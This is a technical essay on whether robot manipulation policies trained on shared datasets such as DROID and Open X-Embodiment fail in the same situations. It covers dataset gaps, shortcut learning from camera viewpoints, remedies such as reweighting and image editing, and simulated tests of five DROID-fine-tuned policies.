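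The same paper considers models that share a pretrained backbone, the part of the model that later training (fine-tuning) builds on. Suppose half of all possible backbones lead to a 2% failure rate on a certain kind of mug and the other half to 18%, for an average of 10%. Two robots built on independently chosen backbones would both fail 1% of the time. If they share a backbone, the rate is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², which is 1.64%. Sharing raises the joint rate because a bad backbone makes both robots more likely to fail, and repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't fix it.

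This is compatible with the CLIP result. Cohen and colleagues compare a shared backbone with separate backbones of the same average quality. Bommasani and colleagues compare a shared backbone with none, so part of the difference may come from the benefits of pretraining.

### How likely is a dataset to miss something?

Cohen and colleagues' limit has a simple interpretation. If a feature occurs in a share p of homes, the probability that n randomly chosen homes all lack it is

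(1 − p)^n

For DROID, n could be 564, the number of scenes, or 52, the number of buildings. Khazatsky and colleagues count a scene as new only if the robot's workspace changes substantially, such as when the robot moves to another room or another corner of the kitchen. Rearranging the objects or changing the tablecloth doesn't count.

If the 564 scenes were independent random draws, the chance of missing a feature found in 1 home in 500 would be 0.998^564, or about 32%. But several scenes may come from the same building, and they will often have the same kind of doors, floors and fittings. For a feature shared across a whole building, 52 is the better sample size, which raises the chance of missing it to about 90%.

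The operators chose their own scenes, so neither number describes a random sample. The protocol encouraged them to look for places with several interesting tasks and plenty of objects. They also had to get the robot's wheeled desk to each scene, so a home up a narrow staircase was probably much less likely to be included than one with a lift. The real chance of omission could therefore be close to 100% for some features and far below 32% for those that operators sought out.

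Including a feature in only one scene may not be enough either. Operators typically recorded up to 100 attempts in a scene before moving on, so a single scene would supply about 0.1% of the dataset's 76,000 successful attempts.

If scenes were sampled at random, the number needed for better coverage would be easy to calculate. Reducing the chance of missing the 1-in-500 feature to 10% would take about 1,150 independent scenes, reducing it to 1% about 2,300, and reducing it to 0.1% about 3,450. Each tenfold reduction takes about 1,150 more scenes, which is the logarithmic relationship in the theoretical limit.

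By the same formula, sharing data does harm when one firm uses another's recordings instead of making its own. Suppose two firms each record 564 random scenes. If they keep the recordings to themselves, the chance that both lack the feature is 0.32², or about 10%. If they pool all 1,128 scenes, the chance that both lack it is still about 10%, and otherwise both have it. Pooling therefore gives each firm better coverage without making a joint gap more likely. But if the second firm records nothing and uses the first firm's 564 scenes, the chance of a joint gap is 32%.

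Cohen and colleagues find that, in one theoretical setting, two models trained on separate halves of the data can fail together less often than a single model trained on all of it fails. That comparison fits two firms that would otherwise use identical copies of one model, but not firms that pool their recordings and train their own policies.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Joint failure above the chance rate is weak evidence of a shared cause, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two robots are tested on the same 100 shelves. Half the shelves are clear, and neither robot fails on them. The rest are crowded, and each robot fails on 40% of those, independently of the other. Each robot's overall failure rate is 20%, so the formula for independent failures predicts 4 joint failures. The expected number is actually 8, which gives a homogenisation ratio of 2 and a ρ of 0.25,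 even though the robots' failures on the crowded shelves are independent.

In this example, looking at the crowded shelves alone gives an expected joint rate of 16% (40% of 40%), and the apparent correlation disappears. But real shelves don't come sorted by difficulty, so researchers often have to estimate difficulty from the same results they are checking for shared failure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared companies and architectures. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that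 their measure doesn't account for some questions being harder, or some wrong answers being closer to correct.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined data from the same two leaderboards. They calculated how much correlation to expect if the chance of a correct response depended on the model's ability and the item's difficulty, and responses were otherwise independent. They counted any correlation beyond that as excess. Once they included difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

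A second experiment complicates this apparently strong evidence against shared blind spots. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models appeared uncorrelated. Correlation among the OpenAI models emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. With only similar models in the analysis, any question they all got wrong had simply looked hard.

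The same thing could happen with robots. In the MolmoSpaces-CommonSense study, all five policies had been fine-tuned on DROID. If an analyst estimated each scene's difficulty from those five alone, a gap in DROID would show up as difficulty, and correcting for difficulty would hide the shared blind spot. The analyst needs results from something not trained on DROID, such as a policy trained on other recordings, a planning system, or a person operating the same arm using the same cameras. If the person succeeds easily where every policy fails, the scene is at least not too hard for the hardware.

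More sophisticated statistics can't replace this judgement. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of joint results, some set of hidden characteristics would make the models look independent. They recommend that analysts decide in advance what kinds of agreement to treat as expected, try several reasonable baselines, and investigate when the results differ. For one of the two leaderboards, they couldn't tell whether the models share a blind spot or the questions they miss are simply hard. On the other, models clustered by developer and model family more than by skill at particular subjects, which suggests some real shared behaviour.

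Testers can get a further clue by recording how each robot fails. If a shelf is simply difficult, robot A might grab the sugar bowl while robot B drops the mug. If both keep grabbing the sugar bowl, difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation, although a sugar bowl that looks like a mug could still cause the same error in two unrelated policies.

### Isolating the effect of the data

A controlled experiment can account for the difficulty of the shelves more directly. The researcher trains pairs of policies with the same architecture, robot and amount of data, varying only how the two training sets in a pair are related, then tests every pair on the same shelves. A shelf that is hard for all the policies is hard in every comparison, so it can't explain why some pairs fail together more often than others with similar failure rates.

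| Training data for the pair | What extra overlap compared with the next row would show |
|---|---|
| The same recordings, with different seeds | The effect of sharing particular recordings |
| Separate halves of one dataset | The effect of sharing a source and its gaps |
| Datasets from different sources | No next row: the remaining overlap reflects difficulty, the architecture, the robot and gaps that both sources have |

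Many studies of correlated errors lack these comparisons. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained different kinds of models on the same datasets and found widespread error correlations. When the models predicted house prices, the errors of every pair were positively correlated. But the study had no matching models trained on separate data, so its results can't show how much of the correlation came from sharing data. Its image tests also give reason to doubt that shared data alone explains the correlation. All the models learned from the same pictures, but the errors of two convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, correlated strongly with each other and only weakly with those of the other models.

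*On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) reports that image models with different architectures generally shared more errors when they had learned more of the same features. Some pairs with few features in common still made similar mistakes. Two robot policies might therefore inherit the same blind spot from a dataset without relying on the same shortcut.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) used a design closer to the one in the table. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture, either on the same images with different seeds or on two separate halves of a dataset. The two kinds of pairs disagreed at similar rates, though the researchers had expected pairs with shared data to disagree much less often. In both conditions, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate of a single network.

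That result implies that the networks' errors overlap a lot. If two networks are each wrong on 10% of images and disagree on about 10%, they must both be wrong on at least about 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. For most of the pairs, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 4.4% to 5% for networks trained on separate images and about 5% to 6.2% for networks trained on the same ones. So two models can have a homogenisation ratio above 4 even if they share no training examples.

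Gorbett and colleagues ran a smaller check of the same kind. They had trained both probes in each pair on the same labelled claims, so they retrained the two probes on separate halves of those claims. The correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and didn't fall for the other, and the rate of shared errors stayed about the same. The underlying language models didn't change, so this tests only the last stage of training. It is roughly comparable to two firms fine-tuning existing policies on different recordings.

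These experiments suggest that sharing the exact training examples often adds little to joint failure. The shared source could still contribute, since both halves of a dataset come from the same collection effort and have many of the same gaps. For robots, comparing different sources matters most but is also hardest to arrange. Laboratories that record different scenes usually have different cameras, tasks and operators too, so the researcher would have to match those or vary them separately.

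The experiment would also need many trials. For two robots that each fail 10% of the time, a test on 100 shelves should produce about 1 joint failure if their failures are independent and 3 or 4 if ρ is 0.3. Chance could easily hide or create a difference that small. On 1,000 shelves the expected numbers are 10 and 37, which are much easier to tell apart. Testing each pair of physical robots on 1,000 shelves would take 2,000 attempts, plus any repeats needed to separate persistent failures from random ones.

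## What do the shared robot datasets leave out?

Most recordings in Open X-Embodiment and DROID show a robot arm indoors, picking up or putting down an object without mistakes. Outdoor scenes and recoveries from mistakes are rare or absent. The datasets also lack many combinations of task, camera angle and robot, even when each appears separately elsewhere in the data. In small controlled experiments, policies failed badly on missing combinations, and adding a little well-chosen data fixed much of the problem.

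### Tasks, rooms and robots

Khazatsky and colleagues compared DROID with Open X-Embodiment by counting the distinct verbs in their instructions and the distinct workspaces in their recordings. Open X-Embodiment is much larger and has more verbs (217, against 86 in DROID), but it has fewer workspaces (311, against 564).

Some of its sub-datasets are very repetitive. MT-Opt has 800,000 recordings but only two verbs and one scene. BridgeData V2 is among the most varied, with 82 verbs, yet *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) reports that "move" and "put" account for 65% of its episodes.

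The number of skills depends heavily on how researchers count them. O'Neill and colleagues found 527 skills in Open X-Embodiment, while *RoboBrain* (2025) lists 132 basic actions in 23 of the collection's sub-datasets. Picking and placing are common in both counts. Most of the 527 skills are forms of the two, and the five most frequent basic actions are pick, move, reach, lift and place. Wiping and assembling are much rarer.

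A rare task isn't necessarily a blind spot. Khazatsky and colleagues argue that the difference between 0 and 10 examples of a task matters more than the difference between 1,000 and 2,000.

The mix of robots is also lopsided. Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) calculated in *OXE-AugE* that four robots (the Franka, the xArm, the Kuka iiwa and Google's robot) supply more than 85% of the real trajectories in Open X-Embodiment. Many of the others appear in only one or two sub-datasets. DROID uses only one type of arm and gripper, but it covers 1,417 camera viewpoints, and its robots handle objects at a wider range of heights and positions than the tabletop set-ups common in other datasets.

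Several omissions are clear from how Khazatsky and colleagues describe DROID:

- **Places.** They sorted the scenes into ten types, all of them indoors: offices, kitchens, dining rooms, bedrooms, bathrooms, living rooms, and hallways or closets. They also checked the scenes that fitted none of these and found no major category missing. Gardens, streets, shops and warehouses must therefore be rare or absent.
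- **Touch.** Each recording contains video, joint positions and speeds, and the position of the gripper, but no measurement of force or touch. A policy can see a paper cup start to buckle but can't learn from this data how it feels just before that.
- **Hands.** Every robot has the same two-fingered gripper, so the data contains no examples of a hand with several fingers turning an object over.

It is hard to tell from counts of verbs and rooms which materials a dataset contains. BridgeData V2 includes cloth, but someone would have to look through the images to find out how many of the cups were made of glass.

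Shared datasets can also leave out whole fields of work. According to *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026), earlier surgical datasets with movement data each came from one institution and one kind of robot. The new dataset pools 780 hours from 20 robot platforms. About 79% of those hours come from surgical systems, so it is probably much less useful for a robot that carries medicine around a ward.

Khazatsky and colleagues tested whether a shortage of scenes hurts performance by training policies on two sets of 7,362 DROID recordings, one drawn from across the dataset and the other from only 20 scenes. The policies trained on more varied scenes did better when the researchers added distracting objects or swapped in unfamiliar ones. Training with all of DROID also beat the next-best method, by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and 17 in changed ones. But all these tests used DROID's own robot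 rig, which gave DROID an advantage over Open X-Embodiment unrelated to scenes.

### Mistakes and recoveries

Suppose a robot closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left and knocks over a mug. If no recording shows a fallen mug, the policy has little to guide its next movement and may keep lifting as though it held the mug. *RESample* (2025) explains similarly why small errors derail policies that learned only from successes, and notes that large imitation datasets rarely include recoveries. A survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), describes the same bias towards successes and adds that developers often discard failed attempts or label them only coarsely.

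DROID's public release includes about 16,000 attempts, roughly one in six, that its operators marked as unsuccessful. Khazatsky and colleagues excluded these attempts when training their own policies and found that this worked well. Including them wouldn't necessarily have taught the policies to recover from mistakes, because a recording that ends with a fallen mug doesn't show how to pick it up again.

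Some newer datasets include failed attempts. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) lists RoboMIND as one example. A developer who pools several public datasets may therefore already have some failures to learn from.

Recoveries can also be recorded fairly quickly. *EgoRecovery* (2026) staged scenes in which a task had already gone wrong and recorded first-person video of people correcting it. This produced more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as steering a robot. The policy then learned from a small number of robot recordings how to turn the human corrections into its own movements. In real-world tests that began from a failure, it succeeded more often than a policy trained only on robot recoveries.

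Developers can also download demonstrations of how to recover from failures. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) provides simulated demonstrations covering 130 tasks, in which a person takes over from a recorded failure and finishes the job. If firms A and B both relied on this dataset, their robots would learn to recover from the same accidents. The accidents missing from their training data would be more likely to differ if each firm recorded its own robot's accidents.

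### Narrow sub-datasets with little overlap

Xing and colleagues looked at how varied the sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment are and how much they overlap. They took the first image of each recording and used pretrained vision models to turn it into a point in space, so that similar images lie close together. They then defined the diversity of a sub-dataset as

1 / average of e^(−t‖u − v‖²)

where u and v are the points for two randomly chosen recordings, ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them, and t is a setting that they fixed at 20. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1. It rises as they spread out.

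Every sub-dataset scored far below standard image datasets on diversity, and even DROID scored several orders of magnitude lower. But the exponential in the score makes such gaps look enormous. If every pair of images were at a squared distance of 0.5, the score would be about 22,000. Doubling the squared distance to 1 would raise the score to about 485 million.

The measure also penalises near-duplicates severely. If DROID's 564 scenes were equally common and the first images within each scene were identical, its score couldn't exceed 564, however different the scenes were from one another. Robot learning needs repeated attempts in the same place, so part of the low score comes from how people collect demonstrations.

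Xing and colleagues measured disparity by applying the same formula to pairs of recordings from different sub-datasets. The sub-datasets were broadly similar, since most show indoor tabletops, but they had almost no close matches with one another. In a plot of visual similarity, they formed separate clusters, while ordinary image datasets overlapped.

The sub-datasets also share few instructions, with only 165 of 182,158 distinct instructions appearing in more than one. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten, so a few must supply nearly all of the total. The overlap in tasks is probably larger, because two laboratories may word the same task differently. Xing and colleagues found that instructions from different sub-datasets were often similar in meaning, and that the images differed more than the instructions did. They suspect this is why policies tend to rely on visual cues and neglect the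 instruction.

A policy can often identify an image's sub-dataset from the robot, the camera angle or even the video quality. *RoboJEPA* (2026) lists frame rates from 1 frame per second in RoboNet to 10 in RT-1. In the clips collected for *RoboGaze* (2026), each camera view appears with only one kind of robot body, because each source dataset used a fixed recording rig. If every top-down view shows a two-armed robot, nobody can tell from those clips alone whether a failure comes from the view or the second arm.

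The same thing can happen by accident within one laboratory. In a Berkeley sub-dataset recorded with a UR5 arm, people moving around changed the background at about the same times the robot changed tasks, so a policy could learn to tell the tasks apart by the background.

### Why variety helps and overlap helps more

The earlier measure of how closely viewpoint and task are linked, 4/(C + 4), has a short derivation. Suppose a developer pools two sub-datasets of equal size that share no tasks or viewpoints. Let u be the task and v the viewpoint, and assume they vary independently within each sub-dataset.

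1. The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from. That is a choice between two equally likely options, or 1 bit of information. It reveals nothing more about the task, so the mutual information I(u, v) is 1.
2. The entropy of the tasks, H(u), measures their variety in bits. In the pooled data it is the average of the two sub-datasets' task entropies, plus 1 bit for the choice of sub-dataset. The same goes for the viewpoints, H(v).
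3. Normalised mutual information is 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)). If C is the sum of the four separate entropies, the denominator is C/2 + 2, and the result is 4/(C + 4).

If each sub-dataset has two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints, each entropy is 1 bit, so C is 4 and the link is 0.5. With eight of each, every entropy is 3 bits, so C is 12 and the link is 0.25.

The normalised figure doesn't show that, despite the added variety, the viewpoint still reveals exactly 1 bit about the task in both examples. A policy trained on the larger sets can still use the camera angle to rule out half the tasks, although this leaves it further from the right action than it would with a smaller set.

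Overlap between sub-datasets reduces the mutual information itself. Suppose one sub-dataset has mugs and bowls filmed from the left and the centre, and the other has bowls and plates filmed from the centre and the right. Each still has two tasks and two viewpoints, but they share bowls and the central camera. The mutual information drops from 1 bit to a quarter of a bit, and the normalised link from 0.5 to about 0.17.

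### The simulated experiments

Xing and colleagues tested these predictions in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a Franka arm. The robot always had to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl started in different places, such as in a drawer or on a shelf. Each half of the training data had its own set of starting places and its own range of camera angles. The researchers then swapped the pairings and watched what the policy did.

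The study tested three policies: a diffusion policy that receives no instructions, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0, which was pretrained on a large collection of robot data. With narrow, widely separated training sets, all three relied entirely on the camera angle and never succeeded on the swapped pairings, even π0 with its pretraining. Widening the range of angles within each half, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and eventually produced successes.

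More starting places also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the diffusion policy, probably because it had no instructions indicating which features of the scene mattered.

In another test, extra variety made performance worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success on new combinations fell to zero. This is because the camera angle then identified the task completely, making the normalised link 1. The link is about 0.46 when ten equally common tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints.

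A developer who points one fixed camera at each of ten workstations may therefore get a worse dataset than a developer who moves two cameras around. DROID's random task choices and occasional camera moves should have weakened this kind of link within each scene.

The LIBERO experiments show that narrow data can cause shortcuts, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Xing and colleagues chose camera angles around the point where each policy's behaviour changed. They also acknowledge that they haven't identified which shortcuts policies learn from the whole of Open X-Embodiment.

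### When the scene gives the task away

If every shelf in the training data holds one mug and every instruction is to take the mug, a policy can do well without reading the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as

I(l; a | v) ≤ H(l | v)

Here l is the instruction, a is the action and v is the scene. The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. When the scene fully determines the instruction, both sides are zero, and ordinary imitation does not push the policy to use the instruction.

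They tested this by training a VLA without any instructions and comparing it with the normal version.

| Test tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| RoboCasa (24 tabletop tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task. The Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, so a policy that chose among them at random would pick the right one about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly what the policy without instructions scored.

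Lian and colleagues conclude that standard policies often ignore language, but their results support the narrower claim that much of the data would let a policy do so. The normal version scored 97.4% on the Goal suite, so it must have used the instructions when the task required them.

The researchers also trained on BridgeData V2 and RT-1's recordings, then tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings. During training, the version without instructions matched the recorded actions almost as well, with an error of 0.13 against 0.08 with instructions, but its success rate in the simulator was almost 0%. A normal version with the same kind of architecture reached 55.2%, so again it can't have been relying on the scene alone. A training method that rewards actions for reflecting the instruction raised this to 66.5%, which suggests that the normal version could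 have made more use of language.

If robots A and B scored well on scenes with one obvious task, their owner would still know very little about whether they share this weakness. To find out, the owner would have to ask each robot for the sugar bowl when the mug is also within reach.

### When pooling hurts

Combining data from mismatched robots can make a policy worse. O'Neill and colleagues didn't align the directions in which the arms move in their training mixture, and some commands specified positions while others specified speeds. The same policy output could therefore move different robots in very different ways.

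The Open X-Embodiment paper compares RT-1, a small model trained on one robot's data, with RT-1-X, which has the same architecture but was trained on data from nine kinds of robot. It also tests RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter model trained on both robot and web data.

| Robot | RT-1, one robot's data | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |
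| WidowX at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |

These robots already had large datasets, and RT-1-X was apparently too small a model to absorb the rest of the pooled data. Pooling usually helped laboratories that had little data. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own method on four of five small datasets.

Pooled data let the large model, RT-2-X, use one robot's recordings to improve another's skills, even though their arms differ. On Google's robot, RT-2-X scored 75.8% on skills found in the WidowX recordings but not in that robot's own data, compared with 27.3% for a model trained without the pooled data. When the researchers removed the WidowX recordings, RT-2-X's score dropped to 42.8%. Firms that avoid shared data to avoid shared gaps would give up this benefit.

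### Adding the missing combinations

Developers can fill gaps in the shared datasets by following a common method with their own recordings or by downloading a finished dataset. Downloading is more likely to give them all the same new flaw.

The simplest remedy is to record something that connects the separate parts of a dataset. In the real-robot test described earlier, π0 had learned one instruction from the left camera and another from the right. When Xing and colleagues swapped the cameras, π0 succeeded only 20% of the time. They added recordings of a third object filmed from both viewpoints, which didn't include the swapped combinations. Success on those combinations still rose to 75%, and the shortcut disappeared.

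The third object helps by making the viewpoint a less reliable guide to the task. When each camera records only its own object, the normalised link is 1. If half of each camera's recordings instead show a third object that both cameras see, the link falls to 0.4.

They also used an image model, ZeroNVS, to generate the missing viewpoints by turning each left-hand image into a right-hand one and vice versa. This raised success to 55%. With ten trials for each swapped combination, 75% and 55% would be 15 and 11 successes out of 20, so the difference between the two remedies could easily be chance. The improvement from 4 successes to 15 is much less likely to be chance.

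Firms A and B have no particular reason to end up with the same new error if each films a third object in its own kitchen. But if both use ZeroNVS to generate their missing viewpoints, both may train their robots on the same distorted edges or misplaced handles.

### Changing the mixture

Another approach keeps the recordings but changes how often each sub-dataset appears in training. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) automated this choice, which developers had mostly made by judgement.

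Re-Mix gives more weight to sub-datasets where the policy's error is furthest above that of a reference model already trained on the same data. Weighting by the policy's error alone works poorly, because some recordings are too noisy for any policy to predict. In an example from *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026), both models have an error of 0.90 on a noisy sub-dataset, while on a cleaner one the policy's error is 0.60 and the reference model's is 0.50. Re-Mix puts its weight on the cleaner one, because the policy can still improve there.

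Hejna and colleagues applied this weighting method to 11 sub-datasets and tested the results on WidowX and Franka arms. Average success was 38 percentage points higher than when they sampled every recording equally, and 32 points higher than with weights chosen by experts. These gains are large but come from four tasks with ten trials each. When they reweighted scenes within the full BridgeData V2 dataset, they saw no notable difference.

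The learned weights cut the share of the Kuka recordings from 24.9% to 12.1% and raised the share of a small sub-dataset called Toto from 3.4% to 16.3%. Xing and colleagues cite this as support for their theory, since they consider Toto more cohesive than the sub-datasets that lost weight. Hejna and colleagues instead attribute Toto's increase to its unusual pattern of actions, which is hard to fit. They say the method tends to favour such datasets whether or not that is desirable. Toto did help in one test, perhaps because its pouring motions resemble flipping a bowl.

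Sima and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search by running it on a model with 15 million trainable parameters, then used the resulting dataset weights to train models with up to 7 billion. The search takes 11 GPU-hours, compared with 192 at the larger size. Average success rose from 68.4% with an even mixture to 76.2%, about the same as with Re-Mix, and success on the worst sub-dataset rose from 51.4% to 68.5%.

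The large improvement on the worst sub-dataset is what someone worried about blind spots would want. But because the weights can be reused, developers may download a published set. If firms A and B both adopted it, they would neglect the same recordings to the same degree, even if they had previously used different parts of the collection. Running the search separately on each firm's own data would reduce this risk, and the search takes only 11 GPU-hours. Reweighting can't add situations that nobody recorded, such as a robot reaching into a crowded shelf.

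### Replacing the robot in the picture

Ji and colleagues tackled the shortage of robot types by editing existing recordings. Their software removes the original robot from each image, fills in the background, replays the movement with a different robot in the MuJoCo simulator, and pastes the new robot into the scene. They did this for 16 sub-datasets and nine robots, producing more than 4.4 million trajectories.

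Training on the edited recordings improved average success by 24% for OpenVLA and 45% for π0 in tests on a Franka arm with two different grippers. In simulation, it also made policies more robust on the original robot when the lighting changed or black rectangles hid part of the view. The policies had presumably learned to rely less on the arm's appearance.

Success depended heavily on the quality of the editing. It dropped by 27–30% when the researchers used a diffusion model to draw the new robots instead of rendering them from a simulator. Some of the generated images had misaligned grippers or inconsistent shapes, and any firm that trained on those images would have been exposed to the same errors.

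The rendered version, which makes up most of the VLAFlow corpus, has the same gaps in objects, rooms and tasks as the original. It also shows every robot performing a task in the same way, although a larger gripper might need to approach a mug from another side.

The software also doesn't accurately work out when an object should hide part of the robot. On a crowded shelf, it might draw the gripper in front of a sugar bowl that is nearer the camera. Firms A and B would then both train on a picture in which the bowl appears out of the way. Ji and colleagues tested mainly simple picking and placing, so their gains don't show whether the edited recordings help or hurt on crowded shelves.

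## Do policies trained on the same data fail on the same tasks?

Xing and colleagues told three policies to put a spoon on a towel in SimplerEnv, and all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. All three had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, where the spoon and towel task appears in the Bridge recordings and the Coke can task appears only in the RT-1 recordings. Such policies tend to rely more on visual cues than on instructions, so the simulated scene presumably looked enough like the RT-1 recordings to trigger a task from them.

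All three policies made the same unusual mistake, which is more direct evidence for the role of shared data than a high rate of joint failure would be. But the result comes from one instruction in one simulator, with no policy trained on other recordings for comparison.

Results from larger studies are mixed. Three policies fine-tuned on DROID succeeded in the same scenes far more often than expected by chance, but no study has separated the effect of training on DROID from the difficulty of the scenes. In other experiments, policies trained on identical demonstrations failed together on some tasks and separately on others.

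### Five policies in simulated homes

Guru and colleagues ran five policies on eight tasks in MuJoCo, with 500 or 1,000 scenes per task. The simulated robot had the same arm, gripper and cameras as DROID's, and every policy was a public version fine-tuned on DROID. Three (π0, π0-FAST and π0.5) are from Physical Intelligence's π family. MolmoAct2 is a VLA that reasons about depth before it acts, and DreamZero is a world action model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

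| Task | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 | DreamZero | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an object surrounded by clutter | 2.8 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Pick an object covered by others | 2.8 | 6.9 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Pick an object from a closed drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pack surrounded objects into a box | 3.3 | 2.2 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Pack piled-up objects into a box | 4.3 | 5.6 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
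| Pick an object by the right part | 9.4 | 13.4 | 19.4 | 26.6 | 23.6 |
| Stack blocks by size | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Pick the mug that hides a ball | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Policies can fail together for a reason unrelated to data, as they did in the mug task. Two mugs drop onto a surface, one over a ball, and the robot has to lift the correct one. This requires remembering where the ball was, and none of the five policies has a memory. All five failed in at least 99% of the scenes. Combining a model that could remember the ball with a separate grasping policy raised success to 28%, compared with 17% when the same grasping policy chose a mug at random.

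In the first task, picking an object out of clutter, the success rate was less than half as high in scenes with five or more other objects near the target as in scenes with none. The researchers hand-labelled 611 attempts by π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2, of which 519 were failures. In 34% of the failures, the gripper never touched any object it could have picked up. In 31% it reached the right object but couldn't grasp it, in 30% it went for the wrong object, and in the rest it hit something on the way. Going for the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop in success in crowded scenes.

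All three policies sometimes grab the sugar bowl instead of the mug. The published results give only totals for each kind of failure, so they don't show whether the policies grab the same sugar bowl on the same shelf.

### Succeeding together

For the first task, Guru and colleagues also checked whether π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2 succeeded in the same scenes. They counted how often each of the eight possible combinations of success and failure occurred in the 1,000 scenes and compared the counts with those expected if the policies succeeded or failed independently.

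All three policies succeeded in 38 scenes, compared with 5.5 expected if they succeeded or failed independently. The χ² statistic, which measures how far the observed counts for the eight combinations of success and failure are from the expected counts, was 264.3. Independent policies would typically give about 4, so chance can't plausibly explain the result.

The paper's expected figure is 5.5 joint successes, but multiplying the three success rates in the table (14.1%, 18.0% and 17.2%) gives about 4.4, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It hardly matters here, since 38 is about seven times the higher figure and nearly nine times the lower one.

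The overlap looks much weaker when measured by failures. Independent policies with these success rates would all fail in about 583 scenes. DreamZero, the most successful of the three, failed in 820 scenes, so all three can't have failed together in more than 820. The homogenisation ratio is therefore at most 820/583, or about 1.4.

The 38 joint successes narrow the range further. All three policies failed in 583 scenes if no scene had exactly two successful policies, and in 772 if almost every success was shared by at least two. The ratio is therefore between 1.0 and 1.3. As backups for DreamZero, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 would have succeeded in between 48 and 237 of the 820 scenes where it failed. If the policies failed independently, we would expect about 237.

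The joint successes also don't require a shared cause in the training data. Suppose all three policies could succeed in a third of the scenes and the rest were too hard for any of them. In that third, the policies would succeed about 42%, 54% and 52% of the time. Even if their results there were independent, all three would succeed together in about 39 scenes, almost exactly the observed number.

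Clutter doesn't seem to affect success enough to explain why the policies failed in so many of the same scenes. If half the scenes were clear, half were crowded, and each policy succeeded three times as often in the clear ones, the expected number of joint successes would rise only from 4.4 to about 8. Other differences between scenes must account for most of the overlap. The benchmark also varies the target object, its position, the camera and where the robot stands, so some targets may have been awkward to grip or hard to see.

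### How crowded is DROID?

Guru and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning data was to blame, so they had an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, examine 396 random DROID episodes and count the objects within 1.5 target-widths of the target in each image.

| Objects near the target | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 13.6% |
| 1 | 109 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 88 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 76 | 19.2% |
| 4 | 32 | 8.1% |
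| 5 or more | 37 | 9.3% |

About 17% of the episodes had four or more objects near the target, which is thin coverage. If the sample is representative, though, DROID's 76,000 successful recordings include roughly 13,000 with that much clutter. Khazatsky and colleagues argue that the first ten examples of a task matter more than the second thousand, which would suggest looking for a condition rarer than clutter. The count is approximate, because an object well behind the target can look close to it in an image.

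Instructions about where to hold an object fit the data explanation better. DROID's instructions almost never mention a particular part of an object, so a policy trained on them has few examples from which to learn what such instructions mean. The policies did poorly when the part mattered, and their success rates roughly doubled when the researchers counted any successful lift. Telling a policy to pick up the pan "by the handle" instead of asking for "the hot pan" made little difference to any of the five. However, the joint test covered only the clutter task, so it doesn't show whether the policies mishandled the same pans.

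The results also show that DROID only partly determines which tasks a policy can do. Architecture and earlier training clearly affect this too. On the first task, DreamZero succeeded more than six times as often as π0, although both were fine-tuned on DROID. DreamZero was better than π0.5 at picking objects out of clutter but worse at packing them.

Even if the policies share a blind spot, its source could be the test setup rather than their training data. All three policies in the joint test used the same simulated arm, gripper and pair of camera views, and all had about 20 seconds to pick up the object. A target that was far away or hidden from both cameras would have been hard for any of them.

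### Robots that didn't learn from DROID

The joint test needs a robot C with the same arm but different training. Guru and colleagues tried one system of this kind, the modular planner TiPToP, on the clutter task. It uses a vision-language model to interpret the scene and then plans the arm's movements, with no fine-tuning on DROID. It also receives depth images, which the learned policies don't.

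TiPToP did nearly twice as well as the best policy, but it also got much worse as clutter increased, and a gap in DROID can't explain that decline. DROID alone is therefore less likely to explain the similar decline in the learned policies.

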